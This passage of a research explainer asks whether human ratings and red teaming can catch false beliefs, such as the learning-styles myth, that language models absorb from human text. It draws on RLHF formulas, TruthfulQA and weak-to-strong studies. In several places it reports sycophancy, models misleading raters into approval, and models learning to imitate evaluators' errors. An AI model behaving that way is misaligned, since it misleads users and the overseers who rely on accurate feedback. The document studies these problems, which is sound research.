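# Can human feedback catch the errors that AI systems learned from humans?

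## What is the circularity problem?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from text that people wrote. Developers then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers, and ask people to look for failures before release. The circularity problem is that a false belief common among people may survive all three steps. The model learns the belief from the text, and the raters and testers fail to notice the error because they share the belief.

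### One false belief, from text to test

Many teachers believe that pupils learn better when lessons match their preferred "learning style", such as visual or auditory. Newton and Miah's *Evidence-Based Higher Education* (2017) reports that researchers have repeatedly tested the idea without finding support for it, yet 58% of the 114 British academics in their survey believed in it. An earlier survey, cited by Richter, Spitzer and colleagues in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (2025), found the belief in 93% of British and 96% of Dutch schoolteachers. *The Persistence of Neuromyths in the Educational Settings*, a review of surveys covering 13,767 people in education, ranks it among the most widespread misconceptions about the brain and learning.

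The belief also appears in the written record. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis* reports that texts for trainee teachers present it as a way to tailor instruction. When an educator in the health professions searches the research literature, 91% of the papers they find will take a positive view of learning styles, according to *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education*.

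A language model is first trained on this record in pretraining, the largest stage of its training. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the words that come next. The result is called the base model. Pretraining trains the model to predict what an author wrote, whether or not the author was right. If a passage in a teachers' handbook begins "Visual learners remember more when", the most likely continuation treats visual learners as a real category. The training text also includes articles that doubt this category, so the base model can produce either view, depending on the text that comes before.

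A base model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

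For example, a teacher might ask an AI system for materials for her visual learners. Answer A suggests diagrams and colour-coded notes. Answer B suggests them too, but adds that matching lessons to a learning style has not improved results. A rater, a person who compares or scores answers for training, then picks one. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the pick only marks the better of the answers shown, and both may be wrong. A rater who believes in learning styles will probably pick A, because the objection in B will seem needless and mistaken.

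The reward model turns many such picks into a score. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and $r(x,A)$ is the reward, a single number for answer A to that prompt. The sigmoid $\sigma$ converts the difference $t$ between two rewards into a probability ($e$ is the base of natural logarithms). If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability that the rater prefers A is about 73%. The developer chooses the reward model that makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

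Running the formula backwards shows what happens to the myth. If a share $p$ of raters picks A, the best-fitting lead for A is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Assume, crudely, that every believer picks A and everyone else picks B. Raters like Newton and Miah's academics would then give A a lead of 0.32, and raters like the British schoolteachers a lead of 2.59. (A real reward model fits many prompts at once, so it would only approximate these values.)

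In the last step the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the whole set of those probabilities. The base model is $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average reward of the answers the model gives. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$, which is zero when the two models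 give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. For example, if the base model gives answers A and B 50% of the time each, and the model in training now gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, the divergence is about 0.19.

The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure. When $\beta$ is small, the penalty dominates and the model stays near the base model. Raising $\beta$ moves the model further from the base model, towards higher reward. Some papers use $\beta$ for the inverse quantity, but here a larger $\beta$ always means a larger move.

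The reward term favours whatever raters liked, and the penalty term keeps the model close to a base model that learned from the teachers' handbooks. Neither term measures whether an answer is true. Developers have good reason to include the penalty, since without it models often drift into nonsensical text that scores well. But Casper and colleagues observe that biases from web text can persist through RLHF, partly because training starts from the base model and the penalty keeps the model close to it.

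Testing comes next, and it includes red teaming, in which people or other models try to make the system fail before its users do and report what they find. A tester who believes in learning styles reads answer A, sees a helpful reply and reports nothing.

Outsiders cannot trace a real belief along this whole path. Lambert notes that as of 2026 nobody had released an open model together with its full human preference data and the methods behind that data. There is a public example of a similar loop, but it uses a program instead of human raters. Perspective API is a classifier that scores text for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes how developers used it to filter text before pretraining and then to grade the resulting models. Text that the classifier wrongly flagged never reached the models, and the grading could not reveal the loss because it relied on the same classifier.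 The problem is milder with human raters because they differ in their judgments, while a single program repeats its mistake every time.

### The argument in steps

Stated generally, the argument runs:

1. Some false beliefs are so common in human text that a base model repeats them.
2. Many raters and testers hold some of the same beliefs.
3. A rater who holds such a belief sees no reason to check it, and prefers an answer that repeats it to one that denies it. A tester who holds it does not report it.
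4. The reward model learns this preference, and training moves the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.
5. Nothing else in training or testing brings in evidence about whether the belief is true.
6. Therefore, where all of this holds for a belief, training leaves the error in place or strengthens it, and testing does not reveal it.

The conclusion covers one belief at a time, so it does not imply that models keep every human error. Premise 1 is also less secure than it looks. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025), Richter and colleagues tested free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 20 myths about the brain and learning. When asked directly whether a statement was correct, the chatbots erred on 26–27% of the myths, while educators typically err on 40–60%. When the researchers built the myth into a teacher's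 request, as in the one about visual learners, the chatbots failed to flag it 51–66% of the time. Adding an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions cut that to 14–24%.

So the chatbots could often produce the correction but did not volunteer it. This is roughly what we would expect if their training text taught them both views and raters preferred agreeable answers. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because it tested finished products, now well out of date, and no base models.

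Premise 5 fails wherever developers have an outside check, meaning evidence of correctness that does not come from a person judging the answer. Lambert explains that for mathematics, they can build the comparison automatically from a correct and an incorrect solution. For programs, they can run tests. A classroom trial could provide an outside check on learning styles, but no developer will run one for each answer a chatbot gives to a teacher.

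Whether premises 2 and 3 hold depends on who is judging and under what conditions. This report uses three working labels, which are not standard terms, to distinguish the cases. All three apply to inherited errors, which are the false beliefs, biases and faulty habits of reasoning that a model acquired from human-made data.

A *visible error* is one that the rater recognises on reading the answer. Most raters would probably recognise the claim that the brain shuts down during sleep as an error. For visible errors, premise 2 is false, so the argument does not apply.

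A *checkable error* is one that the rater would find with more time, expertise or tools, but may miss without them. Suppose the chatbot cites a trial in which students did significantly better with materials in their preferred learning style. *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education* examines such a trial. The effect was very small (0.06 standard deviations), and the control group had only text, so the trial did not directly test whether matching a style helps. A rater with an afternoon and some knowledge of statistics could work that out, but one with only a few minutes could not. Checkable errors therefore put premise 3 in doubt, and the more resources raters get, the more doubtful it becomes.

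A *shared error* is one that the raters or testers also hold, so they see no reason to check it, even when given more time. For such errors, premises 2 and 3 are both true, and the argument can fail only at premise 4 or 5.

The same sentence can fall under different labels for different people. "Visual learners need diagrams" is a shared error for most schoolteachers and a visible one for a psychologist who studies the question. Hiring different raters can therefore move an error from one label to another, but a sceptical minority may not be enough to correct the reward. In the calculation above, 42% of the academics picked the correct answer and the reward still favoured the myth. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods generally treat disagreement between raters as noise, and the majority view prevails.

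### Random mistakes, systematic mistakes and the origin of the worry

The argument depends on raters sharing a false belief, not just on their making mistakes. Suppose every rater knows that learning styles are a myth, but fatigue makes each of them pick the wrong answer one time in five. The correct answer, B, then wins 80% of comparisons and leads by $\ln 4$, about 1.39. The slips shrink B's lead but would reverse it only if they made up more than half of all picks. More comparisons make the estimate more precise. Suppose instead that 80% of raters believe the myth and choose the answer that fits it. A then leads by 1.39, and more comparisons from similar raters make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

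Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known statement of this point in June 2022. Point 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A learner that models the ratings faithfully will model these errors too, so it will correctly predict high scores where raters give them by mistake. Yudkowsky also claims that perfectly maximising such ratings would kill the raters. He offers no experiment to support either claim, but the circularity problem depends only on the claim that the learner will model the raters' errors.

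He next contrasts false beliefs with wrong goals. When a system has a false belief about the world, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", whereas nothing similar corrects a wrong goal. This contrast doesn't exempt factual errors from the circularity problem, because a base model mostly predicts text. When a handbook repeats the learning-styles myth, a model that predicts the repetition has predicted the text correctly, so pretraining doesn't correct the error.

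*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal result related to point 20. It considers an agent that learns from an evaluator's feedback and may learn either to answer honestly or to simulate the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes errors during training, and how those errors arise is learnable, a robustly capable agent is guaranteed to generalise in an undesired way. If the evaluator makes no errors in training but would err on questions outside it, undesired generalisation is a risk but is not guaranteed.

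*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), however, gives a reason why training might correct raters' errors, which would make premise 4 false. A pretrained model may already tend strongly towards the intended behaviour, and "answer truthfully" may be a simpler fit to the ratings than "answer truthfully except where raters are mistaken". The evidence comes from experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels corrected some of them.

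Much then depends on how easily a model can learn the pattern in the errors. Scattered slips are hard to learn because they have no short description. A shared error such as teachers' belief in learning styles is easier, since it can be described in a few words and the pretraining text documents it at length. The optimistic case therefore looks weakest for shared errors.

A 2023 survey of RLHF's problems by Casper and colleagues separates "tractable" problems, which better practice within RLHF could address, from "fundamental" ones, which require another method. It classes two problems with human evaluators as fundamental: people cannot judge difficult tasks well, even with full information and extended time, and models can mislead them into approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the first point about AI systems that do safety research, where many tasks have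 no crisp standard of success and human approval does not indicate correctness.

The survey briefly mentions common misconceptions elsewhere, under simple mistakes due to limited time, attention or care, a problem it classifies as tractable, though it calls that classification marginal. It notes that mistakes can be correlated across raters, and recommends better working conditions and quality assurance. Those measures help with a tired rater who slips one time in five. But a rested, well-paid rater who believes in learning styles will still pick answer A, and a reviewer who shares the belief will approve the choice. The survey's remedy for biased evaluators, selecting and training raters differently, has a better chance of working, provided that whoever writes the training already knows the belief is false.

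## Which human errors do models learn from their training data?

The circularity argument assumes that base models repeat false beliefs that are common in human text. The best evidence for this comes from older models and concerns false statements, such as the learning-styles myth. There is also evidence on faulty habits of reasoning, such as answering a question differently when someone rewords it.

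### Why prediction rewards a common falsehood

Suppose that people often ask in writing whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and that in a share $q$ of those passages the next word is "yes". (The true answer is "no".) A base model gives "yes" a probability $m$ and "no" the remaining $1-m$. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so the average penalty on this question is

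$$L(m) = -q\ln m - (1-q)\ln(1-m)$$

The average penalty is smallest when $m = q$. If 70% of the passages continue with the false answer "yes", the model does best by giving "yes" a probability of 70%, for an average penalty of 0.61. Giving it a probability of only 1% would raise the average penalty to 3.23. Some applications always pick the most probable word, so they would give the false answer every time.

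Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, define an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that is likely in the text a model learned from. They contrast it with an error caused by lack of skill. When they asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14812. The correct product is 152,643. The model made this error because it had not learned to multiply, not because the wrong product is a popular belief.

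Better prediction should improve the arithmetic but make the imitative falsehoods more frequent. Researchers call it *inverse scaling* when performance falls as models grow. Lin and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

### What TruthfulQA found in 2021

To test the prediction more widely, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to get wrong, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3 and threw out questions that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. They marked answers for literal truth but also accepted non-committal replies such as "No comment", so they scored informativeness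 separately.

| Who answered | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest (350 million parameters) | 37% | 14% |
| GPT-3, largest (175 billion parameters) | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3, largest, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 21% |
| One person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The 58% in the third row was the best result for any model, but most of the gain over the second row came from non-committal answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only three points.

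The largest GPT-3 model gave fewer true answers than the smallest, but slightly more that were both true and informative. Small models often counted as truthful because their answers were irrelevant. As GPT-3 grew, it gave more informative answers, and most of them were false. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, which leaves less room for evasive answers.

Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because GPT-3 answered them wrongly, so odd wording might have caused the failures. To check this, they changed one to three words in questions to turn them into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. In GPT-Neo/J, a similar model family that was not used to select the questions, larger models were also less truthful. The checks make odd wording an unlikely explanation,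 though Lin and colleagues concede that weaknesses related to meaning are harder to exclude. None of the checks measured how often each myth appears in the training text, so the link to imitation remains an inference.

For the circularity problem, the person's 94% matters more than the model's 58%. The participant reached that score with a suggested two minutes per question, so a person can recognize or check most of these errors. TruthfulQA shows that models inherit human errors, but it doesn't show that human correction would miss them. It could hardly have done so, because the question writers had to know that a popular answer was false to write a question about it. If they had shared a misconception, they would have left it out or marked it as true in the answer key.

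### How the benchmark aged

Human correction helped models answer more truthfully. The TruthfulQA paper covers newer models in an appendix, including InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on human preferences. These models did better than the original GPT-3, and among the largest models, truthfulness rose with size again.

In January 2025, Evans, Chua and Lin judged in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance, though they had no human score for the version of the test they used. They also reported that base models now seem to improve with size, so the inverse scaling had disappeared even without later tuning. Chat models still did substantially better than base models of similar general ability, which they credit to post-training, which includes RLHF. Training with human feedback therefore seems to have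 reduced errors about well-known myths.

The reason base models improved is less clear. One plausible explanation is that these myths are widely known to be false. TruthfulQA's source for the knuckle question is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, and a model that predicts text well can learn that a debunking often follows a question about knuckle-cracking. Misconceptions that few people have exposed would have few such corrections in the training data, so progress on TruthfulQA may not carry over to them.

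The other possible reason is that test questions have leaked into training data. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, consider TruthfulQA saturated for this reason. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes an accidental leak. The developers' software relied on labels to keep test questions out of the training data, but it let in four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and a collection of inverse-scaling tasks, because each comes as a single set labelled "train" or "validation".

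A model can also do well on the multiple-choice versions without knowing the facts. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on it than on the original, which suggests that the models had not relied on the shortcut.

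However, the new version has its own shortcuts. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built from six surface features, such as the number of negations and the length of the answer. Without seeing the question, it sorted answers into true and false with 68.9% accuracy. Negation mattered most, which isn't surprising because the right answer to a question about a myth is often "no". A model may therefore score well by denying whatever sounds like a myth.

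The answer key has errors too. When Lin and colleagues had an outside researcher check a sample of 100 questions, the researcher disagreed with the key on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the researcher's mistakes. Bang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and found that more than 200 of the answers it lost marks for might have been correct. Much of the problem came from the scoring method, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers and can penalise a model for giving higher probability to a different tone.

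Some of the reference answers are doubtful. According to the key, there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, but Bang and colleagues point to research that disputes this. The key also lists recreational cannabis as illegal throughout Asia, which stopped being true for a time when Thailand decriminalised it. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) notes that nobody has systematically updated the benchmark to follow such changes, although researchers still cite it heavily. The kindergarten question may be a small case of the circularity problem, because people who set out to catch misconceptions may have written one into the key. If so, a model that answered correctly would lose a mark.

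More recent tests each fix part of this problem. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 question pairs on which their classifier does barely better than chance. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation, which makes leakage less likely, but they test for invented facts rather than popular myths. In Richter and colleagues' neuromyth test, a teacher asks for help while assuming the myth is true, which is closer to how people encounter misconceptions in practice.

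### Habits of reasoning

A rater can look up a myth, but a cognitive bias, which is a faulty habit of reasoning, may not show in any single answer. The *framing effect* leads people to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two descriptions are equivalent. In *anchoring*, people shift an estimate towards a number that someone happened to mention earlier. *Belief bias* leads people to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion rather than by whether the conclusion follows.

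Suppose a model recommends a treatment with a 90% survival rate, but would have rejected it if the question had given the 10% death rate instead. A rater who sees only the first answer can't detect the inconsistency. The answer looks sensible, and if the rater is prone to the same effect, it will also feel right. Habits like this are therefore better candidates for shared errors than most of the myths in TruthfulQA. A developer can still detect them by comparing the model's answers to both versions of a question, without asking anyone to judge either answer.

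Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used such comparisons to investigate whether models' biases come from pretraining or from instruction tuning, in which developers train a base model on example requests and responses. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each of the four combinations three times, changing only the random seed (which sets, among other things, the order of the examples), to see how much the results varied by chance.

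They then measured 32 biases in each model. To test for anchoring, they asked the model in one prompt what percentage to allocate for some purpose, and in another they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. They converted the difference between the answers into a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the expected human bias and a negative one means its opposite.

To test whether pretraining or instruction data caused the biases, Itzhak and colleagues checked whether bias scores were more alike among models with the same base or among models tuned on the same data. They used the *silhouette score*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. Base models also mattered more when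 the researchers compared answers scenario by scenario, and in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned.

Even the better grouping has a low silhouette score, about 0.1, which means that its groups overlap heavily. Pretraining therefore influenced the models' biases more than instruction data did, but it did not fully determine them. The biases were also not always visible before tuning. On one measure of belief bias, which uses valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After their original instruction tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most models kept the sign associated with their base model, positive for T5 and negative for OLMo. Tuning seems to have brought out a bias whose direction was largely set by pretraining.

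OLMo's negative score also means its bias ran opposite to the human one, so it can't be a simple copy. The two base models differ in architecture as well as training text, and the experiment does not isolate human writing as the cause. The experiment also involved no training on ratings, so it doesn't show whether raters would weaken these biases or, as with sycophancy, strengthen them.

### Errors that people do not share

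Models can also learn from human text to make errors that people don't. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest they ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. They attributed the worse performance on only one of the 11 to models imitating undesirable patterns in their training text. In that task, the model is told that "if P then Q" is true and Q is false, and must conclude that P is false. Crowd workers agreed with the correct answer 98.8% of the time, so raters would probably have caught this error too.

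The errors on the other ten tasks have different causes. In one task, the model must repeat a sentence that contains a typing error, and larger models more often correct the error. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462 and includes a question that depends on the new value. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. The crowd workers agreed with the correct answer on every example they checked from these two tasks. The circularity argument doesn't apply to such errors, because a rater has no false belief that would keep them from noticing the mistake.

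One in eleven is not an estimate of how rare human-like errors are, though, because the organisers used the crowd workers' agreement to confirm that entrants had labelled the answers correctly. A task built on an error that most people share would have looked mislabelled. The trends were also unstable, since performance on several of the winning tasks fell as models got larger but recovered in still larger ones.

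The argument also doesn't cover invented facts, although raters may well miss them. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models about made-up things, including species and a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Averaged over two sets of questions, Llama 3.1 405B accepted the invention as real 7% of the time, GPT-4o 42% and Mistral-7B 86%. All of these models are now old. Raters don't already believe the bookshop exists. A hurried rater might accept a fluent description of it, but a quick search would expose the error.

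## Can a model taught only by humans become more accurate than they are?

Researchers have trained models that play better chess than any player they learned from, and strong models that outperform the weak models that labelled their training data. These models mostly avoided errors that their teachers made inconsistently or that were hard to copy. In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) claims to prove that a model's accuracy is limited when people both write its training text and correct its answers. That limit concerns errors the teachers share, so it is compatible with these results.

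### One signal for two truths

Rodriguez Dominguez treats human supervision as a channel. The true answer $Y^*$ goes in, and a human signal $S$ comes out, such as a rating, a ranking or a written text. Training then turns $S$ into a model, $\Theta$. If the model learns about the truth in no other way, the three form a chain, $Y^* \to S \to \Theta$, and a standard result called the *data-processing inequality* applies:

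$$I(Y^*;\Theta) \le I(Y^*;S)$$

Here $I(A;B)$ is the *mutual information* of A and B, the amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. In words, training can preserve or lose the information that the human signals carry about the truth, but it can't add any.

This becomes a hard limit when people give the same signal for two different truths. Raters who all believe in learning styles, for example, would prefer the answer that endorses them just as often whether or not matching lessons to styles really worked. In symbols, for a question $x$ and two possible truths $y_1$ and $y_2$,

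$$P(S \mid x, y_1) = P(S \mid x, y_2)$$

The ratings look the same under either truth, so a million more would not help a learner tell which one holds. Its best option is to guess the truth that was more likely beforehand. If the two truths have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the learner will be wrong with probability at least the smaller of the two.

This part of the argument is sound, but it still allows a model to be more accurate than a single rater. $S$ stands for all the human signals together, and a thousand unreliable ratings can carry far more information than one.

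### What the paper proves

Rodriguez Dominguez argues for a stronger conclusion. His main theorem, which he calls Human-Bounded Intelligence, states that a learner trained on human signals keeps some avoidable error however much data it gets. But he assumes that training finds the model that best fits the human signals, and that this model differs from the truly best model by some gap greater than zero. It follows almost immediately that the trained model falls short by at least that gap. Because he assumes the gap, the theorem can't show whether one exists for any real question.

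He derives similar limits in six mathematical frameworks, but the one for RLHF is false as he states it. He claims that whenever the raters' bias favours some models over others, the model they rate highest must be worse than the truly best one. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and raters add 0.5 to the correct answer because it is better written. The bias is uneven, but the correct answer still gets the highest rating, because a bias does harm only if it changes which answer is rated highest.

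The experiments don't support the claim. In one of them, Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human preferences and tested them on 300 more. The models picked the answer that people preferred 40–44% of the time when trained on human ratings alone, and 44–47% of the time when he mixed in scores from a small language model. Both results are below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the set-up, such as reversed labels or ties counted as errors, and he doesn't explain them. The results also don't show a floor on error. With human ratings alone, the largest model's score rose from 35% to 46% as he increased the number of training pairs from 2,000 to 16,000. At 8,000 pairs, all three models did slightly worse with the extra signal than without it.

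His most striking result comes from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A reward model standing in for human judgement ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one 69.6% of the time. Adding an outside signal, whether the solution's final answer matched the answer key, raised this to 100%. But he measured accuracy against the same key, so the experiment shows only that an answer key identifies correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, adding the results of program tests left accuracy unchanged at 48.1%, which he attributes to the way he rescaled the scores before combining them.

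### Does everything pass through human judgement?

The limit also depends on the model having no other source of information about the truth. Rodriguez Dominguez accepts that program runs and document searches can lift the limit, but he counts curated text as a human signal. That classification is too simple for the text that language models learn from. People wrote nearly all of it, but much of it records things that nobody's opinion decided, such as temperatures, election results, the error message from a failed program or the scores in a classroom trial.

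A teacher who believes in learning styles may run a trial, publish a table of her pupils' marks, and conclude that the styles matter. Her conclusion would be the same whichever way the truth lay. The marks would not, because they depend on the pupils. Writing $R$ for records of this kind, the total information available is

$$I(Y^*; S, R) = I(Y^*; S) + I(Y^*; R \mid S)$$

The last term is what the records add once we know the human verdicts. If it is above zero, the ceiling is higher than it would be with human judgement alone.

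So the assumption is false for most language models on most factual questions. It is closer to true where nobody has taken measurements, or where believers publish only the favourable ones. But having information in the training text doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a base model learns to predict the handbooks as well as the tables, and raters then reward the verdict they prefer. Developers can also add outside evidence deliberately, for instance by training on answers that a program can verify, which a later section examines.

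### What a majority can correct

Even without measurements, a model can become more accurate than each of its teachers if their errors cancel out. Suppose 101 raters answer questions that have two possible answers. On 90% of the questions, each rater has a 0.7 probability of being right. On the other 10%, a common misconception lowers that probability to 0.3. On any given question, the raters answer independently.

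One rater will be right on $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$ of all questions. A majority needs at least 51 correct votes, so on an ordinary question the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{101-k} \approx 0.99999$$

On a question with a misconception, the same calculation runs in reverse, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

| Number of raters | Majority right on ordinary questions | Majority right where a misconception misleads | Majority right overall |
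|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 84% |
| 101 | 99.999% | 0.001% | 90% |

A majority vote of 101 raters is 24 points more accurate than a single rater, so a learner that can combine people's answers is not limited by their individual accuracy. Almost all the remaining errors are on questions where raters share a misconception. Adding more raters makes the wrong answer more certain to win on those questions, and overall accuracy stays at 90%.

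On both kinds of question, about 70 of the 101 raters will typically agree, so a tally of 70 to 31 could mean that the popular answer is true or that it is a popular mistake. This is the case Rodriguez Dominguez describes, in which two different truths produce the same signal. With $p = 0.9$, his bound gives an error of at least 10%, which is exactly the level where the majority's error stops falling.

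A developer who compared pairs of raters might also miss the problem. Two raters in this example are both wrong on 13.0% of questions. If each made the same number of mistakes but at random, both would be wrong on 11.6%. The correlation between their errors is about 0.06, which looks harmless but is enough to keep the majority's accuracy at 90%. Panels of AI judges can share errors too, as a later section discusses. I made up the proportions in this example, and nobody knows what share of real questions involves a misconception that most raters hold.

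### Better chess than the players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found something like majority voting inside a single model. They trained small language models on written records of online chess games, leaving out games with players above a chosen skill rating. The models learned only to predict the next characters in the record and never saw a board or a statement of the rules.

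Whether such a model can play better than the people it learned from depends on how it chooses among the moves it predicts. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts a player would. At a temperature near zero, it nearly always picks the most probable move.

Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position, and 10% make each of six different blunders. At temperature 1, a model trained on their moves finds the right move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it finds that move nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model at temperature 1 can't beat its best teacher, because its average result is the average of its teachers' results. A low temperature acts as a vote among the players, which the most common move wins. But if 60% of players made the same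 blunder, the low-temperature model would make it nearly every time.

In the experiment, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues tested each model in 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its difficulty levels. For the model trained on players up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

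The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and variety fell as the rating cap rose. If they are right, players rated 1500 share most of their remaining weaknesses. The measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once.

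The chess models learned from more than human judgement, since the records included the result of each game, which the rules determine. The experiment did not separate the effect of those results from the effect of voting. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the models removed errors, and say their work provides no evidence that the models could find ideas beyond those of a human expert.

### When the well-informed write more

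A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used invented facts so that the researchers knew exactly what each teacher believed. They created simulated experts, had each write paragraphs about fictional people and places, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on those paragraphs. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. The true answers came up repeatedly in the training text, while the errors were spread across many different answers.

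Abreu and colleagues point out that people who lack expertise often share misconceptions, so this kind of voting will sometimes fail. They propose another way for a model to surpass its sources, which they call *skill selection*. It works if people write more about subjects they understand. Suppose 90 people believe a myth and each write one sentence about it, while 10 specialists know better and each write 20. The specialists wrote 200 of the 290 sentences, so a model that picks the most probable answer will give their answer.

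In their experiment, the researchers gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. The model's accuracy came close to 100% when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as they wrote more about subjects they didn't know.

We can therefore predict more precisely whether a misconception will survive pretraining by comparing how much the people who know better write about it with how much those who don't. Believers in learning styles seem to write more than sceptics, at least in the health professions, where most of the papers an educator would find are favourable. A sceptical psychologist may write one critical article and move on to other work, while believers keep producing guides. But people who write about famous myths, such as the one about knuckle-cracking, often do so to debunk them.

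Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model can combine facts that no single expert knew together. For example, if one expert knows which city a company is based in and another knows who that city's mayor is, the model might name the mayor of the company's home city. A larger model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together, and more than 60% when it was allowed to write out the intermediate step. A model could in principle use the same ability to notice that a popular belief conflicts with facts recorded elsewhere. The experiment did not test this, and its experts wrote no false statements.

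### Strong students with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked whether AI systems that become more capable than their human supervisors could still learn the right lesson from flawed supervision. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger base model on those labels, including the wrong ones. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see what it could do with a perfect teacher. Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

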